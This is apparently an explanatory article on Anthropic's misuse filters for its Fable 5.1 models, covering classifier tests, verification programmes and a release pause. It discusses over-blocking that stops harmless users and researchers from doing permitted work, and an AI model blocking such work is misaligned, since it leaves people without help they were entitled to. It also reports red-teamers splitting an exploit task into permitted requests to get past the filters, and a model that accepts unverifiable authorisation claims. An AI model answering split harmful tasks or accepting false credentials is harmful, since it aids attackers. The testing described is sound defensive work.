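Anthropic publishes evidence about misses for cybersecurity. The new classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful examples, so the test can't show further improvement. A perfect score is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how many examples there are and how hard they are. A filter that caught all of 300 examples could still have a true miss rate of about 1%.

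A harder test used an automated attacker that could make 400 calls to the model, learn when the filter had blocked it, and go back to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks about as well as Fable 5. This suggests that the drop in false positives did not come with a large increase in successful attacks, at least of this kind.

Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to attack the filters, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. The filters blocked requests that stated the goal, but splitting up the task was more successful. In 10 sessions, the testers divided it into defensive or educational requests that the rules allow, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained one with the help of a weaker model, which supplied the critical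 final steps.

Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. If so, attackers gained little by getting past the filter. Testing the weaker model alone would check this, and Brown and colleagues ran that comparison for their biology questions. The attacks also took a lot of manual work and did not carry over from one task to another. Still, they show that Fable 5.1's filters can let through every piece of a split task when each piece is permitted.

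Nothing comparable is public for biology, where Anthropic considers the possible harm greatest. A useful report would give the recall of the old and new filters on the same requests, the false positive rate for each subject, and the results of split-task tests. Anthropic may have reasons to withhold some of this, since a list of requests the filter misses would help attackers, but an overall miss rate would reveal little.

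### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

One reason Anthropic gives for blocking broadly is that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they could not find elsewhere. Biology requests are also hard to judge in isolation. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Skilled attackers can use this ambiguity to pass off dangerous work as ordinary research.

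The argument can be written as a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that answering a request leads to serious harm that blocking would prevent, C the cost of that harm, and c the cost of blocking someone harmless. Blocking is worthwhile if

pC > (1 − p)c.

If the harm (C) is a million times as bad as blocking an innocent user (c), it makes sense to block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of causing that harm. This policy could be right even if nearly all the blocked users were innocent. Fallbacks strengthen the argument, because answering with a slightly weaker model makes c smaller than refusing outright would.

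Critics can accept the formula but dispute the values used in it. For a student's question about giraffes, p is practically zero, so a filter that blocks it has failed to distinguish it from dangerous work. Slower research also adds to the cost c. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the filters would affect researchers using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Finally, p is lower if attackers can get the same help from another model, because it counts only harm that blocking would prevent.

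Anthropic says the alternative in June was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it improved the filters. That would have denied the model to everyone, including the majority who never ask about biology. This is a good defence of a broad filter as a temporary measure, but it weakens the longer professionals have to wait for better filters, and some customers are unwilling to wait. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

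### Verified access

Anthropic mainly addresses false positives for professionals by checking the person as well as the request. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved users access to Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology filters. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. At the start of September, a separate Cyber Verification Program offered Opus 5 to security professionals, with Mythos 5.1 due to follow. Businesses can also use Claude Security, which runs Mythos 5.1 to scan their code and suggest repairs but doesn't give them direct access to the model.

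Verification lowers p in the formula for the approved group, so the filter can allow them more. It also improves the filter for everyone else, because once most virologists are verified, a virology question from an unverified account is less likely to be innocent, so blocking it is less likely to be a mistake. The programme works only if people with good reasons can get through it quickly, as with the exception routes that hospitals need for hard stops.

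Checking credentials in advance is safer than asking the model to judge them. Anthropic found in its own assessment that Mythos 5.1 accepts authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. But advance verification can also fail if an approved user misuses the access or loses a password to someone who will. Students, independent researchers and small laboratories may also find it hard to qualify, which would leave them subject to the general filter.

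### The pause in November

On 30 November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is to last until the company's misuse filters improve. It is separate from the delay in training the next model that Lotz (2026) covers in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

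In June, Anthropic chose to release a model behind a very broad filter and refine the filter afterwards, because it wanted to avoid a wait. This time it accepted the wait. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gives the general reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them, and that the industry should slow down enough to do this well. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether.

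The pause spares users another launch like June's but delays the release for everyone. Anthropic could reduce fallbacks on a new model simply by moving the boundary for what the filters flag, so a lower fallback rate would justify ending the pause only if the miss rate, including for harmful tasks split into benign requests, had not risen.
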